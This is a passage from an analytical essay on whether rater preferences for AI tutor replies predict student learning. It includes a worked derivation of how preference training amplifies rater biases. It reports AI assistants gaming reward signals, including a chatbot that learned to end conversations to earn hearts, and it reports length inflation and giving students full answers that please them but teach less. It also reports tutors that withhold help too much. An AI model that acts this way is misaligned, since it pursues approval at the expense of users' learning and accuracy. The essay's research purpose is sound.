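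Correlations of this size can still be useful. Teachers whom observers scored in the top quarter raised their pupils' results by up to 0.11 SD more than teachers scored in the bottom quarter. That difference is about the median effect of the educational programmes that Contractor and Reyes used for comparison. If a school district chose its lowest-rated teachers for a training course, it would, on average, be choosing teachers who needed it more.

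This also helps explain a more optimistic result from Cincinnati. Education Next's *Can You Identify Good Teachers Just By Watching Them?* reports that trained observers from outside the school, using an extensive set of standards, gave scores that reliably predicted pupils' gains in maths and reading. "Reliably" means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the relationship, which could still be too weak to reveal much about any one teacher. The same article mentions a study in which ordinary school evaluations rated 98% of teachers satisfactory, so that rating couldn't be used to tell good teachers from bad ones.

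### From a correlation to a detection rate

A correlation of 0.2 is hard to picture, and what a developer needs to know is how often the rater picks the right one. Suppose someone chooses two teachers at random, and an observer's scores put one above the other. If scores and gains both follow bell curves and are jointly normal (which roughly means that the relationship between them is a straight line with even scatter), the chance that the higher-rated teacher also produces the larger gains is

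P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from a simple picture. Take the difference between the two teachers' scores and the difference between their gains. These two differences have the same correlation, r, as the scores and gains themselves. They behave like the shadows that a random point on a plane casts on two lines through the centre, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The shadows fall on opposite sides of the centre, which means that the rating is wrong, whenever the point lies in one of two wedges as wide as that angle. If r is 0.2, the angle is 78.5 degrees. The two wedges then take up 157 of the 360 degrees, so the rating is wrong 43.6% of the time and right 56.4% of the time.

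| Correlation between rating and gains | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% |
| 0.13 | 54% |
| 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.28 | 59% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Trained observers with good rubrics would therefore be right four to nine percentage points more often than if they guessed. On 90 pairs, an observer whose scores correlated at 0.2 with gains would order about 51 correctly, compared with 45 by guessing. Guessing would get at least 51 right about one time in eight. Showing that such an observer was better than guessing, by the usual standards of evidence, would take about 475 pairs whose true order was known.

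The higher-rated teacher is more likely to be the better one when the two scores are far apart. With a correlation of 0.2, a teacher rated one standard deviation above average has a 61% chance of being better than a teacher rated one standard deviation below. A developer might therefore trust only strong preferences.

Hiring more observers can improve detection only so much. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 14% to 37% of the variation in single ratings, depending on the rubric. With four ratings per teacher, the share rose to between 39% and 67%. If scores based on four ratings correlate at 0.2 with gains, dividing 0.2 by the square root of that share gives the correlation for an unlimited number of ratings. The result is between 0.24 and 0.32, which corresponds to a detection rate of 58% to 60%. The remaining gap between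 that rate and certainty comes from what observers look for and from noise in the gains, rather than from careless raters.

These figures may not apply to AI. The classroom observers scored several lessons by each teacher, while someone who compares two chatbot replies may see only a few hundred words, which should make the rater's job harder. But the full garden solution and the one-line hint differ much more than two trained teachers usually do, and large differences are easier to detect. The correlation could also be negative. If raters like complete answers, and complete answers lead students to copy, raters will tend to prefer the reply that teaches less. A correlation of −0.2 gives a detection rate of 44%, which is worse than chance.

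### Teachers who rated AI tutors

There is plenty of evidence about what teachers think of AI tutors. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues recruited 35 people online who said they had teaching experience. The raters compared 210 pairs of conversations about primary-school maths problems, with five people judging each pair. One tutor in each pair was a person and the other was an AI system built on GPT-4, but nobody told the raters that AI was involved. They judged which tutor was better on engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding, which means helping students reach the answer themselves instead of giving it to them.

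The AI tutor came out ahead on all four qualities, and only its lead on engagement was small enough to be due to chance. But the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.11 for conciseness to 0.25 for empathy. The average over many pairs can still be meaningful when individual verdicts are this noisy, but a single rater's verdict on a single conversation is very weak evidence.

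Each rater's judgments of the four qualities agreed more closely than different raters' judgments of the same quality. The simplest explanation is that raters formed an overall impression of each tutor and based all four judgments on it. Typing errors in the human tutors' messages may have influenced that impression.

The scaffolding scores are the most relevant to learning and the most puzzling. The human tutors labelled the purpose of each message as they wrote it, so the researchers could count how many were meant as scaffolding. When the human had written one such message, raters favoured the AI for scaffolding by an average of 0.18 on the scale from −5 to +5. With three, the average was 1.28. Either the human tutors tried to scaffold but did it badly, or the raters did not recognise it. Testing the students would have helped settle the question, but another AI model had played the students.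 The raters also saw only the first five turns, so they may have judged a slow, patient start without seeing what followed.

Teachers and students can disagree too. In the English course that Coyne and colleagues studied, 1,899 students submitted 20,255 drafts and could like or dislike each AI comment. Four teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, then scored 581 of the comments. Their average score for overall quality, out of five, was 4.12 for comments students had liked, 4.04 for those viewed without a reaction, and 3.83 for those disliked. The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that teachers' ratings and students' reactions measure fundamentally different things.

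There is less data than the number of drafts suggests. Students gave only 597 reactions, and more than 92% were likes, which left fewer than 50 dislikes to analyse. The averages are also in the order expected if teachers and students partly agreed, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A more cautious reading is that any agreement is weak.

The contrast is clearer between the systems that wrote the comments, one of which filled in fixed templates while the other two used GPT-4o. On a sample chosen to represent each system fairly, the teachers scored the template comments much lower, at 3.14 compared with 4.36 and 4.51 for the GPT-4o comments, mainly because the templates rarely explained what was wrong and why. The difference was small among the students who reacted, of whom 90% liked the template comments and 93% to 95% liked the others. The teachers may well be right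 that explanations matter for learning, but the course had no tests that could confirm it.

In an October 2026 synthesis of 88 studies, Adak and colleagues explain why high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that students learned. They divide tutoring into three steps: the tutor judges what the student knows, chooses what to do, and the student responds. A rating of the tutor's reply covers only one of these steps. A tutor can correctly infer that a student is confused about area and then ignore it, or choose a hint that any teacher would approve of but that this student can't use. In one study they cite, the conversational tutor Ruffle&Riley engaged students more than reading did but did not produce significantly more short-term learning.

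Adak and colleagues therefore rank studies by the strongest claim about learners that each can support. From weakest to strongest, the levels are evidence about single responses, judgments of teaching quality, effects on how students behave or perform during the task, measured learning, and learning that lasts or transfers. For 49 of the 88 studies, the strongest evidence was a judgment of teaching quality. The ranking doesn't measure how carefully a study was done, so a careful study of teaching quality can be better research than a sloppy trial. They conclude that AI tutors do teach under some conditions, and they base this on the trials that tested people.

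Teachers' approval and students' results sometimes agree. In the British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM model and came to see it as a source of expert-level teaching ideas. Pupils who had its help got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for pupils whose human tutor worked without it. The margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The trial also surveyed only 17 tutors about one system, so it can't show whether those tutors would have disapproved of a system that taught less.

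### Ratings and test scores for the same AI

No study seems to have reported a correlation between outside ratings of AI responses and the unaided test scores of the students who received them. One may exist, since the field is large and growing quickly. It would be unusual, though, because few of the studies that Adak and colleagues coded measured learning in real people.

*StudentBench* comes closest to answering this question. Northcutt and colleagues gave students a practice version of one section of the GRE, assigned them to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then tested them again without help. Across 2,139 sessions, students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos. Separately, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of the AI tutors' lesson plans. They preferred Anthropic's Opus models, and their choices clearly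 distinguished most of the AI tutors from one another.

The AI tutors compared differently on test scores. Students who worked with Opus 4.8, set to reason at length, gained 16.0 points on average, the most for any of the 12 tutors. Those who worked with the newer Opus 5 gained 12.6 points, the third-lowest average. Northcutt and colleagues don't report a correlation between the experts' preferences and the gains, and they say their rankings of teaching quality are not based on how much students learned. They suggest that some low-ranked tutors taught well because they replied quickly, so students wrote more messages and practiced more. An expert reading a lesson plan could not have known how long each reply would take.

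This test was unfair to the experts because the ranking they had to predict was mostly noise. The 12 tutors' average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. Each average has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so chance would have produced nearly the same spread if all 12 tutors had been equally good. The experts also judged plans rather than conversations, and a plan shows even less of what a student did than a transcript does.

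A better study could use the same data, which Northcutt and colleagues have published without students' identities. Teachers could rate the conversations, and researchers could check whether students in the higher-rated ones gained more. About 800 conversations would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1. The main difficulty is that a strong student's quick, correct answers make the tutoring look successful. Comparing students with similar scores on the first test would remove some of this effect, but not the part due to motivation.

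Even then, the test would only show whether raters can tell a good lesson from a better one, because all of these AI tutors had instructions to teach and students learned from them on average. To find out whether raters can tell when AI reduces learning, researchers would have to include conversations like those in the Turkish trial's plain chat, where students asked for the answer and got it.

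## What follows when models are trained on these ratings

If slightly more than half of raters favour the reply that teaches less, a developer who follows one rater's verdict will do slightly worse than by tossing a coin. Training on many such verdicts can do more damage, producing an assistant that gives the inferior reply nearly every time, because training exaggerates the preferences that raters share. Training would exaggerate a shared preference for good teaching in the same way.

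### From choices to behaviour

Developers start with pairwise preferences and fit a reward model to them, which gives every reply a score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other. If reply A has score r_A and reply B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% for an answer that leads by 1. The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

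Suppose 65% of raters prefer the full garden solution to the hint. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is

ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62

Next, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If nothing held it back, the assistant might drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the usual goal, which is to maximise

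expected reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones, and β is the penalty weight. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical study of why trained assistants agree too readily with users, builds on the exact solution to this problem. The ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two possible replies, this becomes

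odds of a full solution after training = odds before training × e^(0.62/β)

Since e^0.62 equals the raters' odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.86, training raises those odds to a power equal to one divided by the penalty weight. A weight of 0.5 squares the odds, and a weight of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. A model that began with an even split would give full solutions about 78% of the time in the first case and about 99.8% in the second.

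Training stops where it does because of the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.5, moving from 50% to 78% raises the expected reward by 0.17 and incurs a penalty of 0.08. Moving from 50% to 99.8% would raise the reward by 0.31 but incur a penalty of 0.34. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty for the larger move is only 0.07, which is less than the gain in reward.

The result also depends on how often the model gave full solutions to begin with.

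| Full solutions before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 17% | 28% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 83% |

If the model starts out giving full solutions half the time and the penalty weight is 1, training makes it reproduce the raters' split. With a smaller weight, it favors the majority's choice more strongly than the raters did. A model that rarely gives full solutions at first changes little under a heavy penalty, but a light penalty can make full solutions its usual response.

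Training can amplify a small preference. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people compared texts that contained more or fewer of the words that feedback training had probably made common in AI writing. They chose the texts with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Few people would notice such a slight preference in themselves, but with an even start and a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula turns 52.4% into 72%.

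Developers can also generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). If half of a model's replies are full solutions and the reward model always scores those above hints, the highest-scoring of four replies will be a full solution 94% of the time. The size of the preference doesn't matter, so a reward model that had correctly learned a 51 to 49 split in favor of full solutions would produce the same 94%.

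### What the formula leaves out

These calculations do not use the students' unaided test scores. If the full solution taught more than the hint, the same 65% would produce the same 99.8%, and the result would be good for students.

The formula also doesn't account for why raters disagree. A 65% split could mean that everyone slightly prefers the full solution, or that 65 people in a hundred need an answer while the other 35 are studying for an exam and want a hint. Both cases produce the same gap, and with a light penalty the assistant gives nearly everyone the full solution. A reward model can distinguish the people who are studying from those who need an answer only if the prompt contains a clue, such as a mention of Friday's exam.

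*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues in general terms that a reward model can absorb a bias in raters' preferences and that training can then amplify it. Careless ratings do less harm because they pull the split towards 50%, shrinking the gap without reversing it.

Real replies also vary within each type, which can favour hints. Suppose every full solution scores 1, while half of the hints are clumsy and score 0 and the other half are excellent and score 1.4, so that hints average 0.7. With an even start and a weight of 1, training produces slightly more full solutions than hints. With a weight of 0.1, it produces 96% hints, nearly all of them excellent, because strong training favours the highest-scoring replies. A developer who wants an assistant that teaches may therefore need raters to recognise the best hints, even if they dislike most of the others.

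Finally, developers rarely train on preferences alone. They combine several reward models, add examples based on written rules for the assistant's behaviour, and often stop before reaching the formula's ideal solution. So the 99.8% figure illustrates how strong the effect can be, and isn't a forecast for any real assistant.

### Longer answers and more hearts

Length was an early example of this exaggeration. Singhal and colleagues trained small language models on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, technical questions and conversation. In all three, the longer reply was preferred slightly more than half the time. After training on the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

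The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the increase in reward remained for the general questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for the technical questions, so in the first two cases the models had earned most of their extra reward by writing more. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by their length. In the general questions and the conversations, models trained this way did about as well against the untrained model as those given ordinary preference training. However, AI judges made that comparison, and they may have favoured long answers too.

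Removing the bias was difficult. When the researchers balanced the general-question data so that longer answers did not win more often, the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned mostly that people liked longer answers.

These results are from 2023, and developers now watch for the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept length almost constant while training a version of Meta's AI chatbot on a different signal, the heart emoji that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate models for helpfulness and safety, giving the hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one. They then compared the three resulting assistants on at least a million prompts each from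 real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies that said goodbye had earned more hearts than average. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Those questions were mostly offers of further help, so the drop isn't evidence that the assistant stopped tutoring. The results do show that training on reactions to single replies can change how an assistant runs a whole conversation, even if nobody intended that.

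Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the heart predictor's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that real users later gave. Yet Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A reward model can predict approval very well and still be a poor guide to accuracy, which users need more.

### Do general preferences reward good teaching?

In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can recognise good teaching, which takes more judgment than counting words or hearts. They used 482 examples from real online maths tutoring, in which a novice teacher had responded to a student's mistake and an expert had then improved the response. A reward model got an example right if it scored the expert's version higher.

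Two general reward models did only slightly better than chance, although both had done well on a standard test of chat preferences. General-purpose chatbots given written teaching guidelines got less than 70% right. A small model that the researchers had tuned on teaching preferences got 84%. The researchers suggest that a better chat response and a better teaching response are fundamentally different things.

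The researchers built the tuned model's training pairs according to their own principles. A response was usually preferred if it asked a guiding question or probed the student's understanding, and rejected if it contained part of the solution. The principles are sensible, but nobody tested whether students learned more from the preferred responses, or from the experts' versions in the 482 examples, so the 84% measures agreement with a theory of teaching.

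The near-chance result is also less alarming than it may look. If a reward model gives good and bad teaching the same score, training on those scores won't favor either. A result near 50% would then mean that general preferences are indifferent to teaching quality, while one well below 50% would mean that they favor bad teaching. But an average near 50% could also come from strong preferences for good teaching on some examples and for bad teaching on others.

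More recent results show a smaller gap between general and specialised models. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) had four people compare tutors' responses to mistakes in maths. On 414 of these comparisons, a newer general reward model agreed with the human choice 64% of the time. The *MathTutorBench* model agreed 69% of the time, and the paper's best new model, which was only a sixteenth the size of the general one, agreed 74% of the time. Another general model, which takes a written description of what makes a response better, agreed 68% of the time. Such a description may therefore provide some of the benefit of specialised training.

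The 74% is probably slightly inflated, because Petukhova and Kochmar tried many mixtures of training data and chose the best by its results on the same 414 comparisons. They also warn that the *MathTutorBench* test is easy, since novices often wrote generic responses such as "try again". On a similar test, their model and the older one both scored 83%.

The four raters had degrees in computer science or language processing, and might not want the same things as teachers or students. In one conversation, a student worked out 6 × 9 + 2 as 99. One tutor reminded the student to multiply before adding. Another praised the attempt and asked what the student had done first. A points system based on earlier labels scored the reminder well above the question, at 4.55 against 3.30, but the raters preferred the question. Either reply could be better for this student, and there was no test score to show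 which was.

Developers can use teaching preferences to train tutors as well as to judge them. Training can amplify a preference in either direction, so if 65% of raters preferred the hint, the same formula would take a model from an even split to 78% or 99.8% hints. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, had GPT-5 write good responses to students' mistakes and GPT-4.1 make each one worse in a particular way, such as by giving away the answer. They trained models on nearly 30,000 of these pairs and report better factual accuracy and teaching quality. They checked the results with automatic graders and a small human evaluation, but did not test students.

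### Do today's assistants give the answer away?

Macina, Kapur and Sachan argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) that ordinary preference training makes assistants worse tutors. When people judge one reply at a time, they reward immediate help and penalise questions whose value only becomes clear several turns later. The researchers also blame the text that models learn from before preference training, because that text mostly pairs questions with answers. If they are right, a model might give answers away even if no rater had encouraged it.

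Their own tests show that current models can avoid helping too much. They had models tutor a simulated student through 494 maths problems, using a prompt that did not list the criteria for good teaching. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave away the solution in 5% of the conversations and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 7%. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, did so in 93%. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for not helping too much, and 0.97 when its prompt included the scoring criteria.

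Developers of leading assistants still rely heavily on human preferences, so these results are evidence against the idea that such training inevitably produces a model that can't withhold an answer. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a student pastes homework into a chatbot without asking for a tutor. The worked example concerns that default behaviour, which a good tutoring prompt may override.

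Specialising a model for a subject can also make it less likely to give hints. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested small models as tutors for beginners who program by joining blocks on a screen. On a measure of giving hints rather than solutions, two general-purpose Qwen models scored 79% and 78%, while a related model specialised for writing code scored 52%. The study concludes that general rankings of models are a poor guide to how well they tutor.

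### What Claude users approved of

Users can approve of AI replies that may work against them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for risks that Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing messages to a romantic partner that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300.

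The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where it was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the user had gone on to act. Approval was below average if the user had adopted a moral judgment or taken an action that didn't fit their own values, but it remained above average if they had come to believe something false. For example, people who believed Claude about a conspiracy theory were often still pleased with the conversation.

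The fall in approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to identify these conversations, and a user who returns to say that sending the message was a mistake is likely to leave a thumbs-down. Most people who regret something probably never return to the chat to say so. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

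In this study, Sharma and colleagues examined judgment and autonomy, and did not test whether anyone learned anything. They explicitly say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A student who copied the full garden solution and learned nothing would not normally count as a case of any of the three risks. Conversations about education and careers were common in the main sample, and fewer than 1% of them showed a moderate or severe risk.

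A parallel with learning is still plausible. A student who wrongly thinks they understand quadratic equations can't see that anything is wrong, just like someone with a false belief. If the parallel holds, users are most likely to give a thumbs-down when they notice the damage, and a loss of learning is easy to miss.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would amplify these tendencies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that carried one of the three risks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling with a standard reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The share of risky replies hardly changed as the reward model chose from more candidates. It should have risen if the reward model had the same preferences as those found in the thumbs-up data.

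The AI that classified the replies made some inconsistent judgments, so the test might have missed a small effect. Still, the test suggests that a developer can collect ratings that favour a harmful kind of reply without building a reward model that strongly favours it. But the reward model didn't reduce the risky replies either, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that training on immediate preferences may not be enough to make them less common.

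### Does preference training lower learning?

No study seems to have tested directly whether training an assistant on preferences makes its users learn less. The trials with students mostly compared AI with no AI, or compared different instructions given to the same model. The studies of preference training measured rewards, reactions and the text of replies. The claim that preference training lowers learning is therefore an inference from separate findings.

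The inference depends on four claims: raters prefer replies that do the work for the student, training makes those replies more common, students respond by doing less themselves, and this lowers their unaided scores. The Turkish trial and the experiments with reliable assistants support the last two, at least for students who ask for answers and copy them. The results on length and hearts support the second. The first is the least certain. Most of the programming students preferred direct help, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that longer responses tended to get higher scores. But students in Li, Liu and Ye's experiment gave higher ratings to the version of ChatGPT that taught them more, so training on those ratings might have produced a better tutor.

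Preference training could also raise learning by making answers more accurate. Raters are fairly good at noticing errors, and wrong answers may have caused part of the loss in the Turkish trial. Overall, the training might then help students who study the answers but hurt those who copy them.

A developer could settle the matter by training a copy of a model on general preferences and randomly assigning students to practise with the original, the copy or a textbook. Students would have to be free to ask for whatever they liked, because the training might affect them mainly by making complete answers easier to get. To separate this effect from differences in accuracy, the developer could give both versions the correct solutions in advance, as Liu and colleagues did with their fraction problems. A fourth group could use a copy trained on teaching preferences, to test whether reward models that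 agree with experts produce assistants that teach more. Copies trained on ratings given after a test, or on students' later success, would need the same comparison.

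## Rubrics that ask observers about teaching

Training makes an assistant produce more of whatever its raters reward, so a developer who wants a better tutor can start by asking raters which reply is better teaching instead of which is more helpful. A rater who may well choose the full garden solution as more helpful might choose the hint as better teaching.

These rubrics still rely on outside raters, who see only the conversation. Judges have failed to pick out effective teachers, both by intuition and with an established rubric. A new rubric therefore needs evidence that it directs raters to the parts of a conversation that predict learning.

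### Experts who play students and experts who watch

In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM team (2024) tested a model it had adapted for teaching. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a student's goal, personality, opening message and plan for the conversation, along with the AI tutor's instructions. In one, the student has written a Python program to count the vowels and other letters in a sentence, but the totals are wrong. The student wants a quick fix and answers questions as briefly as possible. The tutor has instructions not to hand over the code.

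More than 160 experts with tutoring experience played the students. Each acted out a scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. Every conversation had to last at least ten turns.

A separate group of more than 220 experts read the transcripts. For each tutor, they rated their agreement with 29 statements, such as "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly". They then compared the two tutors on five questions, using a seven-point scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. On average, three experts judged each pair.

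On average, the experts preferred LearnLM by 31% over OpenAI's GPT-4o, 11% over Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model it was based on. If 100% means "much better", 31% is roughly "slightly better". Models that wrote longer replies did not clearly get better ratings. This is encouraging because length strongly influenced general preferences, but a comparison of four models can't rule out a bias toward longer replies.

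*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), by the same team, reports a larger contest between newer models and explains why it uses whole conversations. General comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena send both models the same user message at every turn, so the user can't respond to each model separately. But a tutor's skill often shows in how it responds to the student's reply. Suppose two tutors open with the same hint about the garden, and the student replies with w + (w + 3) = 40. One tutor notices that the student has added the sides, while the other repeats the hint and then supplies the equation. A rater who saw only their first replies would have to score them equally.

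In an ordinary conversation, the student's messages also give some evidence of whether the help is working. This procedure loses most of that evidence, because an expert who already knows how to solve the problem plays the student and decides when to appear to understand. So the transcripts show how a tutor behaves with different kinds of student, but they can't show that anyone learned.

In the arena, 189 educators played students and 206 experts judged the conversations. Excluding ties, the experts thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better tutor in 82% of its contests with GPT-4o and 61% of those with ChatGPT-4o, the version then running in OpenAI's app. But the educators ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. One educator commented that a lazy student would love ChatGPT-4o but that it was no good as a tutor.

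Google's researchers attribute the disagreement to a difference between what students find helpful and what is good teaching. Slow replies may also explain it. The educators who played students often complained that Gemini was slow, and one reported waiting ten minutes for a reply. The judges read finished transcripts, so they wouldn't have noticed the delays. If slow replies discourage real students from practising, the educators' lower opinion of Gemini may have reflected an obstacle to learning that the judges missed.

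### What the rubrics reward

The arena's rubric has 25 items. Nine are about how the tutor presents information, including whether replies are clear, well organised and a suitable length. Four are about active learning, such as whether the tutor asks questions. The other 12 cover feedback, curiosity and adapting to the student. The full garden solution would score well on most of the nine presentation items and badly on the four active learning items. If a developer averaged all 25 items, presentation would count for more than twice as much as active learning. Google avoids this by reporting each group separately.

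Separate scores are useful only if raters can judge the qualities separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 82.0% and 84.4% on all five groups. It may have been about equally good at everything, but the scores would look the same if raters formed one overall impression and repeated it. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found signs that teachers did this when rating AI tutors on four qualities.

All 25 items also describe the tutor. Several cover whether the tutor encouraged the student to do the work, but none covers whether the student did any of it. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether students accept that encouragement. They scored more than 9,000 conversations from nine collections on a five-point scale based on the common elements of four existing sets of criteria, including LearnLM's. The examples in the table are invented replies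 to a student who has written w + (w + 3) = 40.

| Score | Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the student the answer | Full working, ending with 5 metres by 8 |
| 2 | Mostly tells, then adds a token question | Full working, then "Does that make sense?" |
| 3 | Gives part of the answer away | "Area means multiplying, so what is w times (w + 3)?" |
| 4 | Withholds the answer and steers towards the next step | "You've added the sides. How do you find a rectangle's area?" |
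| 5 | Points at the mistake and leaves the thinking to the student | "What does w + (w + 3) measure?" |

GPT-5-mini, an AI model, did the scoring. It was instructed not to treat length, fluency, formatting or an authoritative tone as evidence of good guidance, and the same instruction could help human raters. A long, polished explanation that states the answer should get 1 or 2, while a short question aimed at the student's error can get 5. In a check on 550 examples, the model told better tutoring responses from worse ones 94% of the time. The labels on those examples follow much the same principles as the scale, so the result shows that the model applied those principles consistently, but not that the principles predict learning.

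Neagu and colleagues also scored whether students followed the tutor's lead, on a scale from −1 (the student sets the direction) to +1 (the student follows).

| Conversations | Average guidance score, by collection | Average score for following the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Four collections for developing and testing tutors | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three real chatbots designed to guide students | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
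| Two real chatbots not designed to guide | 1.4 to 1.7 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

(The 0.68 comes from a collection that its creators had filtered to show effective use.)

Real students often ignored a tutor's question and asked their own. The question would still earn full marks under a rubric that scores only the tutor. Google's scenarios handle this better than most because they include bored and evasive students. But the experts who played those students had to continue for at least ten turns, and real students can leave sooner.

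Among the real chatbots, students followed the tutor somewhat more when it guided more, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.35 in the two groups. The researchers consider this link weak. It is also hard to interpret, because the tutor and the student influence each other. In one example, a chatbot guided a student for several turns until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. Such an exchange lowers both scores, even if the guidance had no effect on the student's behaviour.

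*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses AI judges to test more broadly whether assistants support people's ability to direct their own lives. One of its six measures, "Encourage Learning", uses 500 simulated messages in which a user wants help understanding something and asks the assistant not to tell them the answer. Each reply starts with 10 points and can't score below zero. The AI judge deducts 7 points for stating the answer, 5 for giving a method that leaves the user nothing to think about, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 4 for leaving out necessary background. It also deducts 2 for giving no direction for further learning and 2 for being confusing.

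The 25 models tested, all released in 2025 or earlier, averaged 34% of the available points. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%. A typical reply explained the topic step by step and then stated the answer anyway.

On this measure, the full garden solution would lose at least 16 points and score 0. The question "What do you know about the area of a rectangle?" might lose 6 points for missing background and direction, and score 4. Ranking the question above the solution is reasonable when the user has asked not to be told the answer, but much less reasonable when the user has made no such request. The measure therefore tests whether an assistant can respect a wish to learn, and offers little guidance on how it should treat other users.

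To check the AI judge across all six measures, the researchers asked 468 online workers to score 900 replies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The AI judge's agreement with the workers' average was 0.58, while a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. A developer could therefore get steadier scores by replacing online workers with an AI judge. But the study did not test any students. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials in education and warn developers against treating the scores as targets.

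### Does a rubric reward withholding for its own sake?

On the five-point scale, a tutor can earn the top score only by fully withholding the answer. Training an assistant on that score could teach it to answer every question with another question. Raters would rate it highly even though students who needed an explanation would never get one. Neagu and colleagues raise this problem themselves, arguing that a student who ignores a tutor's question may be avoiding work but may also know exactly what help they need.

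A classroom trial in Britain provides some evidence for the objection. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors checked every message that LearnLM drafted before a pupil saw it. They changed about a quarter of the drafts, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace of the conversation to avoid frustrating the pupil. All five tutors the researchers interviewed described this problem. One said that LearnLM would ask pupils to dig deeper into why a correct answer was right when they already understood it and wanted to move on. An expert using a rubric might have rated those unedited questions highly.

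Google's 2024 and 2025 rubrics both address this by having raters judge whether the tutor helps effectively when a student is stuck and whether it avoids withholding information unproductively. At least one expert who played a student marked LearnLM down for being too reluctant to give an answer that the student clearly needed. So raters can penalise excessive withholding, at least when it is obvious, but they may miss it when the transcript doesn't show how long the student has been trying.

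Trials with students suggest that some withholding helps, since students learned more from the guided version of ChatGPT and from the guarded tutor in the Turkish trial than from the unrestricted alternatives. But withholding wasn't the only difference, because the guided version also supplied background knowledge and the guarded tutor had the teachers' solutions. In an experiment that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, students learned no more from another tutor designed to guide them than from ordinary ChatGPT.

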